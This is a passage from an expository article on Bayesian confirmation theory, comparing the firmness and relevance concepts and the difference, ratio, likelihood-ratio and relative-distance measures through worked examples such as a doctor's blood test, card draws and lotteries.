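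Popper concluded that degrees of confirmation cannot be probabilities and that Carnap's theory contradicted itself. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel replied that the objection was purely verbal. Salmon sides mostly with Carnap. Evidence can raise one probability and lower another, yet leave the second higher than the first, without any paradox, and Carnap's system had separate formulas for the posterior probability and for the change in it. In the preface to his second edition (1962), Carnap conceded that the first edition had been unclear and distinguished "firmness" from "increase in firmness". Popper was right that a posterior probability does not measure how much the evidence has contributed, but his charge of inconsistency applies only to Carnap's wording.

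Drawing a number at random from 1 to 10 illustrates the same point and shows how the two concepts differ. Suppose the evidence is that the number is 5 or less. The probability that it is 1 rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the probability that it is 3 or more falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so the hypothesis that became less probable is still three times as probable as the other. Given the same evidence, "the number is 1" and "the number is 1 or above 5" are equivalent, and both have a probability of 0.2. They are therefore equally confirmed in the sense of firmness. In the sense of relevance, the evidence supports the first, which rose from 0.1, and counts heavily against the second, which fell from 0.6.

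According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the firmness and relevance concepts of confirmation share one principle and differ in a second. Both hold that, of two pieces of evidence, the one that leaves a hypothesis more probable confirms it more. Firmness adds that evidence confirms two hypotheses equally if they are equivalent given that evidence. Relevance adds that evidence with no content, such as "it will rain or it won't", confirms every hypothesis equally, which in practice means not at all.

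### Hempel's conditions

Before either definition was in common use, Hempel listed conditions that any acceptable definition of confirmation should meet. They are useful for comparing the two definitions because each condition sounds obvious, yet the definitions differ in which ones they satisfy.

The entailment condition requires a report to confirm whatever it entails. For example, the report that an object is black should confirm that it is black or grey. Firmness satisfies this condition because P(H|E) is 1 whenever E entails H. Relevance satisfies it except where H was already certain. If a biologist has already seen one black swan, a report of a second one entails that black swans exist but cannot make that more probable. Salmon reports that Carnap repaired the condition for relevance. Excluding cases in which background knowledge already settles H is enough, and little is lost.

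One form of the consistency condition says that a report cannot confirm two hypotheses that contradict each other. Firmness satisfies this condition because two incompatible hypotheses cannot both have a probability above 1/2. Relevance violates it, but here firmness looks like the worse guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient with an infection of unknown origin who does not respond to antibiotics. The failure counts against a bacterial cause and so seems to support each of several viral diagnoses, although at most one of them is right. Suppose, using invented figures, that the prior of a bacterial cause is 0.6 and the priors of three viruses are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Antibiotics fail in 20% of bacterial cases and 90% of viral ones. After the failure, the probability of a bacterial cause falls to 0.25, and those of the viruses rise to 0.38, 0.19 and 0.19. The failed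 treatment therefore supports all three viral diagnoses by relevance but none of them by firmness, though by firmness it does support the statement that the cause is a virus (0.75).

The special consequence condition, that evidence confirming H also confirms everything H entails, is the hardest to give up. Hempel argued that a consequence of H asserts nothing beyond what H asserts, so support for H should carry over to it. The condition holds for firmness, because a consequence of H is always at least as probable as H.

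Under the relevance definition, the condition fails in the doctor's case. Suppose that H1 and H3 are infections and H2 is not, so H1 entails that the patient has an infection. The positive test raises the probability of H1 from 0.10 to 0.19, but it lowers the probability of an infection from 0.50 to 0.29, because the probability of H3 falls by 0.30 while that of H1 rises by only 0.09. The doctor therefore has evidence for one infection and against infection in general. This is not surprising, since most positive results come from patients with H2.

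Relevance cannot satisfy the condition, as the antibiotic case shows. If E raises the probability of a hypothesis, it must lower the probability of that hypothesis's negation by the same amount. The positive test raises the probability of H2, so it lowers the probability of not-H2. But H1 entails not-H2, since the patient has exactly one of the three conditions. The test therefore confirms H1 and disconfirms something that H1 entails. The same happens whenever evidence confirms two rivals at once. If a failed antibiotic supports several viral diagnoses, then support does not always pass from a hypothesis to its consequences.

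An argument of Hempel's leads to the same conclusion. He considered the converse rule, that evidence which confirms H also confirms any hypothesis that entails H, and found that it conflicts with his other conditions. The report "this is a raven" confirms itself. By the converse rule, it would also confirm "this is a raven, and Hooke's law holds" (Hooke's law concerns the stretching of springs). By the consequence condition, it would then confirm Hooke's law, and by the same steps any report would confirm anything. Hempel dropped the converse rule. That rule also fails in general on the relevance account, but the report still confirms the combined statement, which entails it, so the account has to reject the consequence condition. The report raises the probability of the combined statement by establishing one of its two parts, and leaves the probability of Hooke's law unchanged.

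More than one rule is lost, because evidence can raise the probability of each of two hypotheses while lowering the probability that at least one of them is true. Salmon retells Carnap's example of a chess tournament in which ten players have equal chances of winning. The five local players are a junior man, two junior women and two senior men. The five visitors are two junior men and three senior women. News that a woman has won raises the probability that a visitor won from 0.5 to 0.6, and does the same for the probability that a senior won. Yet it lowers the probability that the winner was a visitor or a senior from 0.7 to 0.6. Both rises come from the same three women, while the news rules out four men who were visitors or seniors. Similarly, two pieces of evidence can each raise a hypothesis's probability but lower it when combined. News that a local player won raises the probability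 of a male winner from 0.5 to 0.6, and so does news that a junior won. Together they reduce it to 1/3, because only one of the three local juniors is a man.

Salmon found such results hard to accept. He imagined a researcher with evidence that confirms viral pneumonia in a patient and also confirms bacterial pneumonia, but disconfirms pneumonia. This can happen only if the patient might have both kinds at once, because the increases in probability add up when the diagnoses exclude each other. Still, confirmations in the relevance sense cannot in general be combined. If two laboratories each report a result that favours a hypothesis, they cannot conclude without further calculation that the results together favour it.

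A business example shows why evidence can reasonably support a hypothesis without supporting everything the hypothesis entails. An analyst learns that one company in an unnamed industry increased its revenue last year. This is some evidence that every company in the industry did, since a general boom would explain it. But the company may have taken customers from a competitor, so the news could lower the probability that a particular competitor's revenue grew, even though that growth follows from the hypothesis that every company's revenue grew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case against the special consequence condition and against the rule that evidence for a generalization always supports its next instance.

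Maher explains the tension in Hempel's list by supposing that Hempel had relevance in mind for some principles and firmness for others. One black raven may raise the probability that all ravens are black, but it cannot by itself make that probable, so the principle that instances confirm a law fits only relevance. The consistency and consequence conditions fit only firmness. In a 1964 postscript, Hempel broadly accepted Carnap's treatment of the matter.

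### Evidence that would confirm either way

By relevance, if E confirms H, then not-E disconfirms it. The proof takes one line. Before the evidence arrives,

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

so the prior is a weighted average of the two possible posteriors. If one of them lies above the average, the other must lie below it. For H1, the posterior is 0.19 after a positive test and 0.03 after a negative one, and weighting these by 0.42 and 0.58 gives back the prior of 0.10.

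Firmness has no such restriction. The probability of not-H1 is 0.81 after a positive test and 0.97 after a negative one, so both results confirm, in the firmness sense, that the patient does not have H1.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes described a case in which a court asks a forensic psychiatrist about a father suspected of abusing his child. If the child reports abuse, the psychiatrist says this confirms the father's guilt. If the child reports none, the psychiatrist says this also confirms it, because violence has frightened the child into denial. Dawes thought this reasoning inconsistent, and relevance explains why. The psychiatrist might have good grounds for thinking that abused children deny abuse more often than other children do, but then a report of abuse would have to count in the father's favour. The psychiatrist can consistently say that guilt remains probable whatever the child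 says, but that is a statement about prior suspicion, which the interview has not strengthened.

### Why surprising predictions count for more

Relevance also recovers what was right in hypothetico-deductivism, the view that a hypothesis gains support when its predictions come true. Suppose that H entails E, with the help of background knowledge if necessary, and that H has a prior above 0. Then P(E|H) is 1, and Bayes's theorem reduces to

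P(H|E) = P(H) / P(E)

If P(E) is below 1, dividing P(H) by it gives a larger number, so E confirms H. The smaller P(E) is, the larger the posterior. A hypothesis with a prior of 0.1 rises to 0.11 if it correctly predicts something that had a probability of 0.9, to 0.2 if the probability was 0.5, and to 0.5 if it was 0.2. (P(E) can't be lower than 0.1 here, because H contributes that much.) If P(E) is 1, the formula leaves the probability of H unchanged, which makes it hard to explain how evidence that scientists knew before they had the theory can confirm it.

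P(E) averages the probability of E over H and all its rivals, so a prediction is surprising in this sense when it is improbable under the rivals. If a rival also entails E, observing E raises the probability of both hypotheses by the same factor and so doesn't favor either over the other.

The result also explains why varied evidence gives stronger support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the hypothesis that all mammals carry a certain gene. Finding the gene in tigers and elephants supports this hypothesis more than finding it in tigers and lions, and in experiments most people, including children, agree. The hypothesis entails both pairs of findings, but tigers and lions are close relatives, so we would expect them to share the gene even if some other mammals lacked it. Finding it in tigers and elephants is less probable beforehand, so it raises the probability of the hypothesis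 more.

Firmness gives no comparable rule about predictions. If a hypothesis with a prior of 0.1 passes a test with P(E) = 0.25, its probability rises to 0.4, but under firmness with a threshold of 1/2 the evidence still disconfirms it. Many Bayesians now reserve "confirms" for relevance because calling a fourfold gain a disconfirmation is so far from scientific practice. The statistician I. J. Good drew the same conclusion from the opposite case, in which evidence lowers a probability but leaves it close to 1.

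Entailment is only the limiting case. For any H with a prior above 0, dividing Bayes's theorem by P(H) shows that E confirms H exactly when P(E|H) is greater than P(E), that is, when E is more probable given H than it is overall. Whether E confirms H therefore depends on its rivals, because their priors and likelihoods affect P(E). This is why the same positive test could confirm H2 for the doctor and slightly disconfirm it for her colleague, who had put most of his credence in H1.

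### What firmness is still good for

Posterior probabilities still matter for decisions. When the doctor decides what to prescribe, she needs to know how probable each diagnosis now is, and it would be a bad mistake to treat H1 because the test "confirmed" it while H2 stands at 0.71. The same goes for an engineer who has to rely on a theory. For either decision, it doesn't matter which piece of evidence raised the probability, or whether the last one lowered it a little.

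Confirmation as firmness also carries over from a theory to its consequences, which confirmation as relevance need not do. If a theory is highly probable, so is each of its consequences, and an engineer can use any one of them without a new calculation. Keynes and Carnap both worked in this tradition. It suited Carnap's hope that logic would fix the priors, because a high posterior is impressive only if the prior was reasonable.

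A threshold causes trouble when someone combines several probable statements. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. With a threshold of 0.99, the rules of the lottery confirm that each ticket will lose, even though one must win. Firmness therefore violates Hempel's full consistency condition, which requires everything that a report confirms to be consistent taken together, although it satisfies the condition for pairs of hypotheses. Salmon mentions the philosopher Risto Hilpinen's proposal to avoid this lottery paradox by accepting a hypothesis only if it meets a relevance requirement and is highly probable.

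Carnap wanted the degree to which the evidence confirms H to also be the degree of confidence a person should have in H. In *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support* (2006), Branden Fitelson rebuilds Carnap's project on relevance and argues that it can meet Carnap's main requirements without any theory of logical probability, provided that it drops this link between confirmation and credence. Dropping the link seems worthwhile, because support and confidence are different quantities, as the doctor's 0.19 shows, and she can already work out how confident to be by conditionalizing.

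### Achinstein's objection

The philosopher Peter Achinstein denies that raising a hypothesis's probability is either sufficient or necessary for being evidence for it. As Maher summarizes the account, E is evidence for H, roughly, if H is probable given E and it is also probable, given that both are true, that H explains E, E explains H, or something else explains both. The second requirement prevents rain from counting as evidence that triangles have three sides, since nothing about the rain explains why they do.

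Evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability might not confirm it. Learning that a friend has bought one ticket out of a million in a lottery raises the probability that she will win, but hardly anyone would call the purchase evidence that she will win. A rise in probability might not be necessary for confirmation either. Suppose that 20% of patients with some illness recover untreated, that drug A cures 95%, and that drug B cures 90% but cancels the effect of A. If a patient who has taken A then takes B, his probability of recovery falls from 0.95 to 0.90, yet his taking B still looks like excellent evidence that he will recover.

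Defenders of relevance can answer the lottery case by saying that support comes in degrees. The ticket is evidence, but so weak that mentioning it would mislead. For the drugs, they can appeal to background knowledge. If we already know that the patient has taken A, learning that he has taken B slightly lowers his chances. If we assume that nobody has treated him, it raises them from 0.20 to 0.90. People probably have this second comparison in mind when they call taking B evidence, because B has made A irrelevant. This answer works only if people are prepared to say which background they are assuming, and they seldom do.

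Achinstein's own conditions have the awkward result that E can be evidence for H even when E makes H less probable. He argues that this agrees with ordinary usage, but the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, among others, has criticized his reasoning. In the doctor's case, a positive test would not be evidence for not-H1 on his account unless some explanation linked the two. There is such an explanation, because a patient who lacks H1 most likely has H2, which produces positive results. So the test would count as evidence against H1 even though it nearly doubled the probability of H1.

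The account also has trouble with evidence that accumulates. If the patient repeatedly tests positive, and the tests are independent, the probability of H1 rises from 0.10 to 0.19, 0.26, 0.32, 0.39, 0.46 and, after the sixth positive, 0.53. With a threshold of 1/2, the first five results together are not evidence for H1, but all six together are, even though the sixth multiplied the odds of H1 against H2 by 4/3, just as each of the others did.

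## Choosing a measure of how much the evidence confirms

The positive test raises the probability of both H1 and H2, so it confirms both in the relevance sense. To work out which diagnosis it supports more strongly, the doctor needs a confirmation measure, a function that gives the degree to which E confirms H. Philosophers have proposed many such measures, but most of the debate concerns four, which do not all give the same result for the blood test.

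### Four measures

The difference measure, D, subtracts the prior from the posterior:

D = P(H|E) − P(H)

The ratio measure, R, divides the posterior by the prior. By Bayes's theorem, it also equals P(E|H)/P(E):

R = P(H|E) / P(H)

The likelihood ratio measure, L, compares the probability of the evidence if H is true with its probability if H is false. The result is also the factor by which E multiplies the odds of H against not-H:

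L = P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)

The relative distance measure, Z, expresses the change in probability as a share of the largest change that was possible in that direction:

Z = [P(H|E) − P(H)] / [1 − P(H)] if E raises the probability of H

Z = [P(H|E) − P(H)] / P(H) if E lowers it

Irrelevant evidence scores 0 on D and Z, and 1 on R and L. Many writers take the logarithm of R and L, which makes irrelevant evidence score 0 on those too.

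| Diagnosis | Prior | Posterior | D | R | L | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 1.90 | 2.12 | 0.10 |
| H2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 1.43 | 2.50 | 0.43 |
| H3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.24 | 0.16 | −0.76 |

For example, the likelihood of H1's negation is (0.30 + 0.04)/0.9, or 0.38, and dividing 0.8 by that gives 2.12. The probability of H1 rose by 0.09 out of a possible 0.90, so Z is 0.10.

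H1 scores higher than H2 on R, but H2 scores higher on the other three measures. This is because R depends heavily on how probable the hypothesis was before the evidence. H2 started at 0.5, so no evidence can more than double its probability. Even a proof of H2 would score only 2, barely more than the 1.90 that H1 gets from a test that leaves it improbable.

### When two measures are equivalent

Two measures are ordinally equivalent if they always rank confirmations in the same order of strength. The dispute about measures is mostly about these rankings. R and its logarithm are ordinally equivalent. So are L and a measure that John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1952, (L − 1)/(L + 1), which runs from −1 to 1. H1 scores 0.36 on their measure and 2.12 on L, while H2 scores 0.43 and 2.50, so H2 ranks higher on both.

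When the hypothesis and its prior stay fixed, D, R, L and Z all rank evidence the same way, because each increases with the posterior. If the doctor asks which of two tests would support H1 more strongly, she can use any of the four. The measures can give different rankings when she compares different hypotheses, or the same hypothesis with different priors.

Some other measures fail even when the hypothesis stays fixed. Carnap considered P(H & E) − P(H) × P(E), Robert Nozick proposed P(E|H) − P(E|not-H), and David Christensen proposed P(H|E) − P(H|not-E). Suppose that the laboratory assigns each blood sample at random to one of two machines, and that the doctor's report names the machine. This detail is irrelevant to the diagnosis, so the posterior of H2 is 0.71 with or without it. Yet adding it reduces the support for H2 from 0.09 to 0.045 on Carnap's measure, from 0.36 to 0.18 on Nozick's,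 and from 0.37 to 0.27 on Christensen's.

Steel (2007), in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle*, rejects such measures because, he argues, information is relevant to a hypothesis only if it can affect decisions that depend on whether the hypothesis is true. A person who maximizes expected utility makes the same decisions whenever her posteriors are the same, so two pieces of evidence that lead to the same posterior must confirm equally. Steel replies to the objection that evidence concerns knowledge rather than practical choice by arguing that the decision can simply be whether to accept the hypothesis. His argument assumes that people learn evidence with practical certainty, because a person who remains unsure of E also needs to consider P(H|not-E).

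### The assumption behind each measure

D, R, L and Z all pass Steel's test, so choosing among them takes further assumptions. For each measure, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one or two conditions that single it out up to ordinal equivalence. These theorems assume that confirmation depends only on the probabilities of H, E and their combinations, and that evidence confirms a hypothesis more when it gives that hypothesis a higher posterior.

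The condition for D is called disjunction of alternatives. If A and B exclude each other, E should confirm "A or B" more than it confirms A exactly when it raises the probability of B. Suppose that E raises A from 0.10 to 0.30 and B from 0.30 to 0.31. On D, the support is 0.20 for A and 0.21 for "A or B", as the condition requires. On R, it falls from 3.0 for A to 1.5 for "A or B", and on L from 3.9 to 2.3. Z satisfies the condition here, but not if E instead lowers B to 0.29. The score for "A or B" should then be lower than the score for A, but Z gives 0.32 for "A or B" and 0.22 for A. This is because Z divides the increase in probability by the distance from the starting probability to 1, which is 0.60 for "A or B" and 0.90 for A.

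R is the only one of the four that obeys the law of likelihood, which says that E confirms one hypothesis more than another exactly when it is more probable given that hypothesis. R equals P(E|H)/P(E), and P(E) is the same for every hypothesis, so only the likelihoods can make a difference. The positive test has a probability of 0.8 given H1 and 0.6 given H2, so H1 must come out ahead. (Whether the law is true is a separate dispute, which also concerns people who reject priors altogether.)

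The condition for L is modularity, which requires that if two pieces of evidence are independent given H and also given not-H, the degree to which one confirms H should not depend on whether the other is already known. Suppose the doctor has ruled out H2, which leaves H1 at 0.2 and H3 at 0.8, and repeated tests are independent in this sense. One positive result raises H1 to 0.67, and a second raises it to 0.94.

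| Evidence | D | R | L | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First positive result | 0.47 | 3.33 | 8 | 0.58 |
| Second positive result | 0.27 | 1.41 | 8 | 0.82 |

Only L gives the two results the same weight. On D and R the second result seems to count for less, and on Z for more, although it came from the same test and was just as reliable. L therefore suits anyone who wants to measure how good a test is, apart from what the doctor already believed. This advantage is smaller when H has several rivals. With all three diagnoses still open, repeated tests are independent given H1 but not given not-H1, which covers both H2 and H3. L for H1 therefore changes as the evidence shifts credence between H2 and H3.

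Z follows from a comparison with deductive logic. If E entails H, then not-H entails not-E, but H need not entail E. The corresponding condition for partial support is contraposition: whenever E confirms H, not-H confirms not-E to the same degree. If E refutes H, then H also refutes E. The corresponding condition is commutativity: whenever E disconfirms H, H disconfirms E to the same degree. On Z, the positive test supports H1 to degree 0.10, and not-H1 supports a negative test to the same degree. The positive test counts against H3 to degree −0.76, and H3 counts against a positive test to the same degree. On D, the two degrees of support for H1 and a negative test are 0.09 and 0.04, so D violates contraposition.

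Each condition sounds reasonable, but no measure can satisfy the conditions for two of the four measures, because any two of them rank some case differently. R's ranking differs from those of the other three in the blood test example, L's differs from D's and Z's in the repeated tests, and D's differs from Z's in the "A or B" example. Coherence gives no reason to prefer any of the conditions, since all four measures use the same probabilities.

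### Tests with playing cards

In *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support* (2002), Ellery Eells and Branden Fitelson try to rule out some measures using examples that anyone can judge. In one, a card is drawn at random from a standard pack. Let E be "the card is the seven of spades" and H be "the card is black".

| Evidence and hypothesis | D | R | L | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven of spades, for "black" | 0.50 | 2 | infinite | 1 |
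| Not the seven of spades, for "black" | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| Black, for "seven of spades" | 0.02 | 2 | 2.04 | 0.02 |
| Seven of spades, for "not black" | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Learning that the card is the seven of spades proves that it is black, whereas learning that it is some other card barely changes the probability that it is black. So evidence can support a hypothesis much more strongly than the absence of that evidence would undermine it. The other four measures reflect this difference, but Christensen's does not.

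E should not always support H exactly as much as H supports E. Learning that a card is the seven of spades proves that it is black, but learning that it is black only raises the probability of the seven of spades from 1/52 to 1/26. R gives both a value of 2. This is a serious defect, and it is not limited to cases where the evidence proves the hypothesis. Eells and Fitelson point out that the example still works if a very reliable but fallible assistant reports the card.

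Eells and Fitelson also think that E should support H exactly as much as it counts against not-H, because any credence one gains, the other must lose. On D, the seven of spades scores 0.50 for "black" and −0.50 for "not black". On R, it doubles the probability of "black" and reduces the probability of "not black" to 0, and these changes differ in size on any scale that treats doubling and halving as equal. Eells and Fitelson admit that this argument is not conclusive, and their case against R does not depend on it. The argument does rely on thinking of support as an amount of credence, which is how D measures it.

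D and L passed all their tests. Z was not on their list, and it passes too.

### Milne's argument for the ratio

The philosopher Peter Milne gave the strongest defence of R. Milne (1996), in *log[P(h/eb)/P(h/b)] Is the One True Measure of Confirmation*, listed five conditions he thought any measure should meet, and proved that only the logarithm of R meets them all. One condition is that a measure be positive exactly when E raises the probability of H. Another is that if two pieces of evidence are equally probable overall, the one that H makes more probable supports H at least as much as the other. The last is that if two hypotheses give E the same probability, E confirms them equally.

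Milne's conditions compare P(E|H) with P(E), the overall probability of the evidence. Huber (2008), in *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure*, showed that if they compare P(E|H) with P(E|not-H) instead, almost the same proof leads to the logarithm of L as the one true measure. L already satisfies Milne's first four conditions, as Fitelson had noticed, so the choice between R and L depends on the last one. That condition is a weak version of the law of likelihood, which defenders of L reject.

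Milne gave a separate reason for it. If two theories both entail E, he argued, then E cannot discriminate between them, and so must confirm them equally. Steel considers three meanings of "discriminate". If it means confirming one theory and disconfirming the other, E cannot do that, but it may still confirm one more than the other. If it means confirming them to different degrees, the argument assumes its conclusion. If it means standing in different logical relations to them, the premise is false. For example, "the card is a spade or a club" and "the card is the seven of spades" both entail "the card is black". Learning that the card is black proves the first hypothesis and leaves the second with a probability of 1/26, but both score 2 on R.

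Steel does not conclude that R is useless. An archaeologist dating the abandonment of a site compares hypotheses such as "3,000 years ago" and "3,001 years ago", which give different values to one quantity. These hypotheses exclude each other, so evidence that proved one would refute the rest, and no case like that of the black card can arise. Most applied Bayesian statistics compares hypotheses of this kind. The objections to R apply when one hypothesis entails another, or when rival theories do not share basic concepts.

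### Small probabilities and the case for L

George Schlesinger, another defender of R, gave an example that many philosophers have since used against D. Engineers believe that a type of aircraft has a one in a billion chance of crashing on any flight, until an inspection reveals a flaw that makes the chance 1 in 100. Soldiers about to land gliders behind enemy lines have a 26% chance of dying, which bad weather raises to 27%. Most people would say that the inspection supports "the plane will crash" far more than the weather supports "the soldier will die". But D is practically equal in the two cases, at about 0.01, and is higher for the glider by one part in ten million. L, the factor by which the odds rise, is about ten million for the aircraft and 1.05 for the glider. Z has the same problem as D, since it is 0.010 for the aircraft and 0.014 for the glider.

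In 2009, José Zalabardo combined this case with two other conditions to argue that L is the only adequate measure among D, R, L and Nozick's. One condition is that if two hypotheses give equal probability to their evidence, the better confirmed is the one whose evidence would be less probable if the hypothesis were false. Glass and McCartney (2015), in *A New argument for the Likelihood Ratio Measure of Confirmation*, pointed out that this condition conflicts with the intuition about the aircraft. Suppose that the probability of one hypothesis rises from 0.67 to 0.99 and that of another from 0.10 to 0.76. The first has increased by about half and the second more than sevenfold. If people are impressed by the large relative increase in the aircraft case, they should judge the second hypothesis better confirmed, but L gives it 28.5 and the first 38. Glass and McCartney therefore restricted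 Zalabardo's condition to hypotheses that share the same evidence, and argued that L was still the only one of six measures to meet all the conditions.

Roche, in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*, found a small error in this argument. When both hypotheses give the evidence a probability of 0, L is 0 for both and cannot rank them. Requiring the probability to be above 0 fixes this. His larger objection is that L does not measure how much E increases the probability of H. He considers four ways to make that idea precise, each using the distance between P(H|E) and some other probability of H, and finds L inadequate on all four. A defender of L can accept this and say that L measures a change in odds. But the aircraft example then supports her position less, because it impressed people by seeming to show a large increase in probability, and R handles it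 equally well.

### The case for Z

Vincenzo Crupi, Katya Tentori and Michel Gonzalez wanted a measure that would extend deductive logic, so in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* (2007) they require a conclusive argument to score higher than any inconclusive one. Suppose someone rolls a fair die. "It landed on 2" proves that it did not land on 1, while "It landed on 1 or 2" raises the probability that it landed on 1 only to one half. D fails the requirement, scoring the proof 0.17 and the inconclusive argument 0.33, because "not 1" was already probable and its probability could rise only a little. R also fails, with scores of 1.2 and 3. L and Z meet the requirement. On L the proof scores infinity and the other argument scores 5, and on Z they score 1 and 0.4.

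Crupi and colleagues then tried to repair the measures that fail. They took seven, including D and R, and divided each score by the score that the same measure would give if E entailed H or, when the evidence was unfavourable, if E refuted H. All seven became the same function, Z. (Nicholas Rescher had noticed the formula in 1958 but preferred to multiply it by P(E).) This shows that Z results from requiring the same maximum score for every hypothesis. Someone who thinks that proving a near-certainty adds little would not require that.

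They also refined the tests with card examples. Drawing a jack supports "face card" more than drawing a face card supports "jack", but drawing an ace refutes "face card" just as drawing a face card refutes "ace". So support should not be the same in both directions, but opposition should be. To check this in cases short of proof, they imagined two devices, each 95% accurate, one reporting whether a card is an ace and the other whether it is a face card. If the devices err independently, each report counts against the other to degree −0.47 on Z. The two degrees are −0.12 and −0.06 on D, and 0.46 and 0.50 on L. The researchers find it clear that the two should be equal. The example counts against D, but less clearly against L, because few people could have firm intuitions about the difference between 0.46 and 0.50.

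For unfavourable evidence, Z is R minus 1, so it depends only on the likelihood of H and the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose that half the patients with H3 are left-handed and that this has nothing to do with the disease or the test. The positive result then counts against "H3 and left-handed" exactly as much as against H3, at −0.76. On L the longer hypothesis is disconfirmed less, scoring 0.20 against 0.16 for H3, and on D it is disconfirmed half as much. Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, treat cases of this kind as a new paradox, because adding an irrelevant claim should not rescue a failing hypothesis. Z avoids the paradox, but Glass and McCartney reject Z because of the same feature. On their condition, if two hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, the one whose negation makes the evidence less probable must score higher, and here that is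 the longer hypothesis. Crupi and Tentori seem to have the better argument, because the added claim is irrelevant to the evidence and so gives no reason for a higher score.

Z does worse when favourable and unfavourable evidence arrive together. Suppose again that only H1 and H3 remain, at 0.2 and 0.8. A positive test raises H1 to 0.67, and then a result from a different test, eight times as probable given H3 as given H1, brings it back to 0.2. The two results cancel exactly. On D the scores are 0.47 and −0.47, and on L they are 8 and 1/8. On Z they are 0.58 and −0.70, which wrongly suggests that the evidence against H1 was stronger. This happens because Z has different denominators for rises and falls, so its scores combine in a regular way only if all the evidence points in the same direction. In *A Problem for Confirmation Measure Z* (2021), Fitelson, who has long defended L, raises a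 further objection that he considers serious.

### How people judge support

Psychologists have tested whether any of these measures matches ordinary judgement. Tentori, Crupi and two colleagues ran an experiment with 26 people, which Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez later reanalysed with more measures. The experimenters used two urns. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. For each participant, they secretly chose one urn at random and drew ten balls from it without putting any back. After each draw, the participant judged how much the result supported the hypothesis that the urn was A and the hypothesis that it was B.

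The measures score such a sequence differently. If the first five balls are all black, the first ball scores 0.17 for urn A on D and the fifth only 0.03, because the probability of A is already close to 1 by then. The score instead rises between the first ball and the fifth on the other two measures, from 2 to 2.4 on L and from 0.33 to 0.57 on Z. The researchers correlated each participant's ten judgements with the ten scores on each measure, then averaged the correlations over the 26 participants.

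| Predictor | Average correlation, urn A | Average correlation, urn B |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| L | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| R | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| D | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Posterior probability | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The posterior was the worst predictor of the judgements, so the participants were not simply reporting how probable they thought each urn was. This is some evidence that people without training distinguish support from firmness. Z and L predicted the judgements clearly better than D and R did. Z did better than L for 18 of the 26 people, but the difference between their average correlations was not statistically significant for urn A and only just reached significance for urn B.

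One small experiment with urns cannot settle which measure best describes human judgement in general, and a good description would not show that the measure is right. Nozick's measure did nearly as well as L, with 0.73 and 0.75, although an irrelevant detail can halve its scores. The authors do not suppose that people do these calculations in their heads. They cite earlier work on arguments about animals, in which people did not generally judge that a premise and a conclusion support each other equally. This finding counts against R as a description of how people reason.

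### Arguments that depend on the measure

Fitelson pointed out in 1999 that several well-known Bayesian arguments are valid on some measures of confirmation and invalid on others, and that their authors often hadn't noticed. Philosophers call this the problem of measure sensitivity.

In 1983, for example, Popper and David Miller argued that evidence never gives a hypothesis any inductive support. Any hypothesis H is equivalent to the conjunction of "H or E" and "H or not-E". The evidence E entails "H or E", so its support for that part is merely deductive. Popper and Miller took "H or not-E" to be the part of H that goes beyond the evidence, and E lowers its probability unless E was already certain or makes H certain. In the doctor's case, the positive test raises the probability of "H2 or E" from 0.62 to 1 and lowers that of "H2 or not-E" from 0.88 to 0.71. On D these changes are 0.38 and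 −0.17, which add up to 0.21, the support for H2. So all the support for H2 seems to come from the part that E entails, while the rest of H2 becomes less probable.

The support for H2 does not divide in this way on the other measures. On R the two factors are 1.61 and 0.81, and their product is 1.31, but H2 scores 1.43. On L the support for "H2 or E" is infinite, so no finite loss from "H2 or not-E" could bring the total down to 2.5. Donald Gillies defended the argument, so he also had to defend D. Many Bayesians would reject the argument whichever measure they used, because they deny that "H or not-E" is the part of H that goes beyond E. But a Bayesian who uses D and accepts that description must also accept the conclusion.

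The choice of measure also affects Bayesian explanations of scientific practice, such as why varied evidence is better than repetitive evidence. The earlier explanation, that surprising predictions confirm more strongly, holds on all four measures because it compares different evidence for one hypothesis. Explanations that compare support for different hypotheses are more likely to depend on the measure. No measure satisfies both the law of likelihood and modularity, so a philosopher cannot use the first in one argument and the second in another.

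### One measure or several

Some Bayesians respond that they need no measure of confirmation, because credences and conditionalization already tell a person what to believe. Steel answers that anyone who records data has to decide which details to leave out, and that such decisions commit a person to a view about confirmation. Suppose that two researchers each observe 100 results of a process that produces ones and zeros, and each gets 50 ones. One had planned to stop after 100 observations and the other after observing 50 ones. Every hypothesis about the process gives the first researcher's result twice the probability it gives the second's, so the posteriors are the same. On D, R, L and Z, the stopping plans therefore make no difference to the support. On Carnap's or Nozick's measure, the first researcher's support is twice as strong. This is a real disagreement about scientific method,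 since statisticians of the Neyman–Pearson school, who judge methods by how often they would lead to error, think that the stopping plan matters.

Steel defends what he calls restricted pluralism, the view that some measures are unacceptable but no single one is best for all purposes. Joyce says more about why. According to Huber, he holds that R and L measure different relationships, both important. R compares a hypothesis's probability before and after the evidence, and L compares its odds against its negation before and after. Huber suggests that proofs like Milne's, which derive a measure from a list of conditions, are best read as describing what each measure tracks. They cannot settle which of these things to care about.

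This seems right for D, R and L, each of which measures something people want to know. D is the change in the doctor's credence, R is the factor by which a diagnosis has become more probable, and L is how strongly the test result favors a diagnosis over its negation, given the priors of the rivals. Z also has a clear meaning, the share of the remaining distance to certainty that the evidence has covered, but its scores are hard to combine. The drawback of pluralism is that "The test confirms H2 more than H1" is incomplete until the speaker names a measure, and anyone who picks the measure after seeing the scores can make either diagnosis seem better confirmed.

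## Weighing one hypothesis against another on the same evidence

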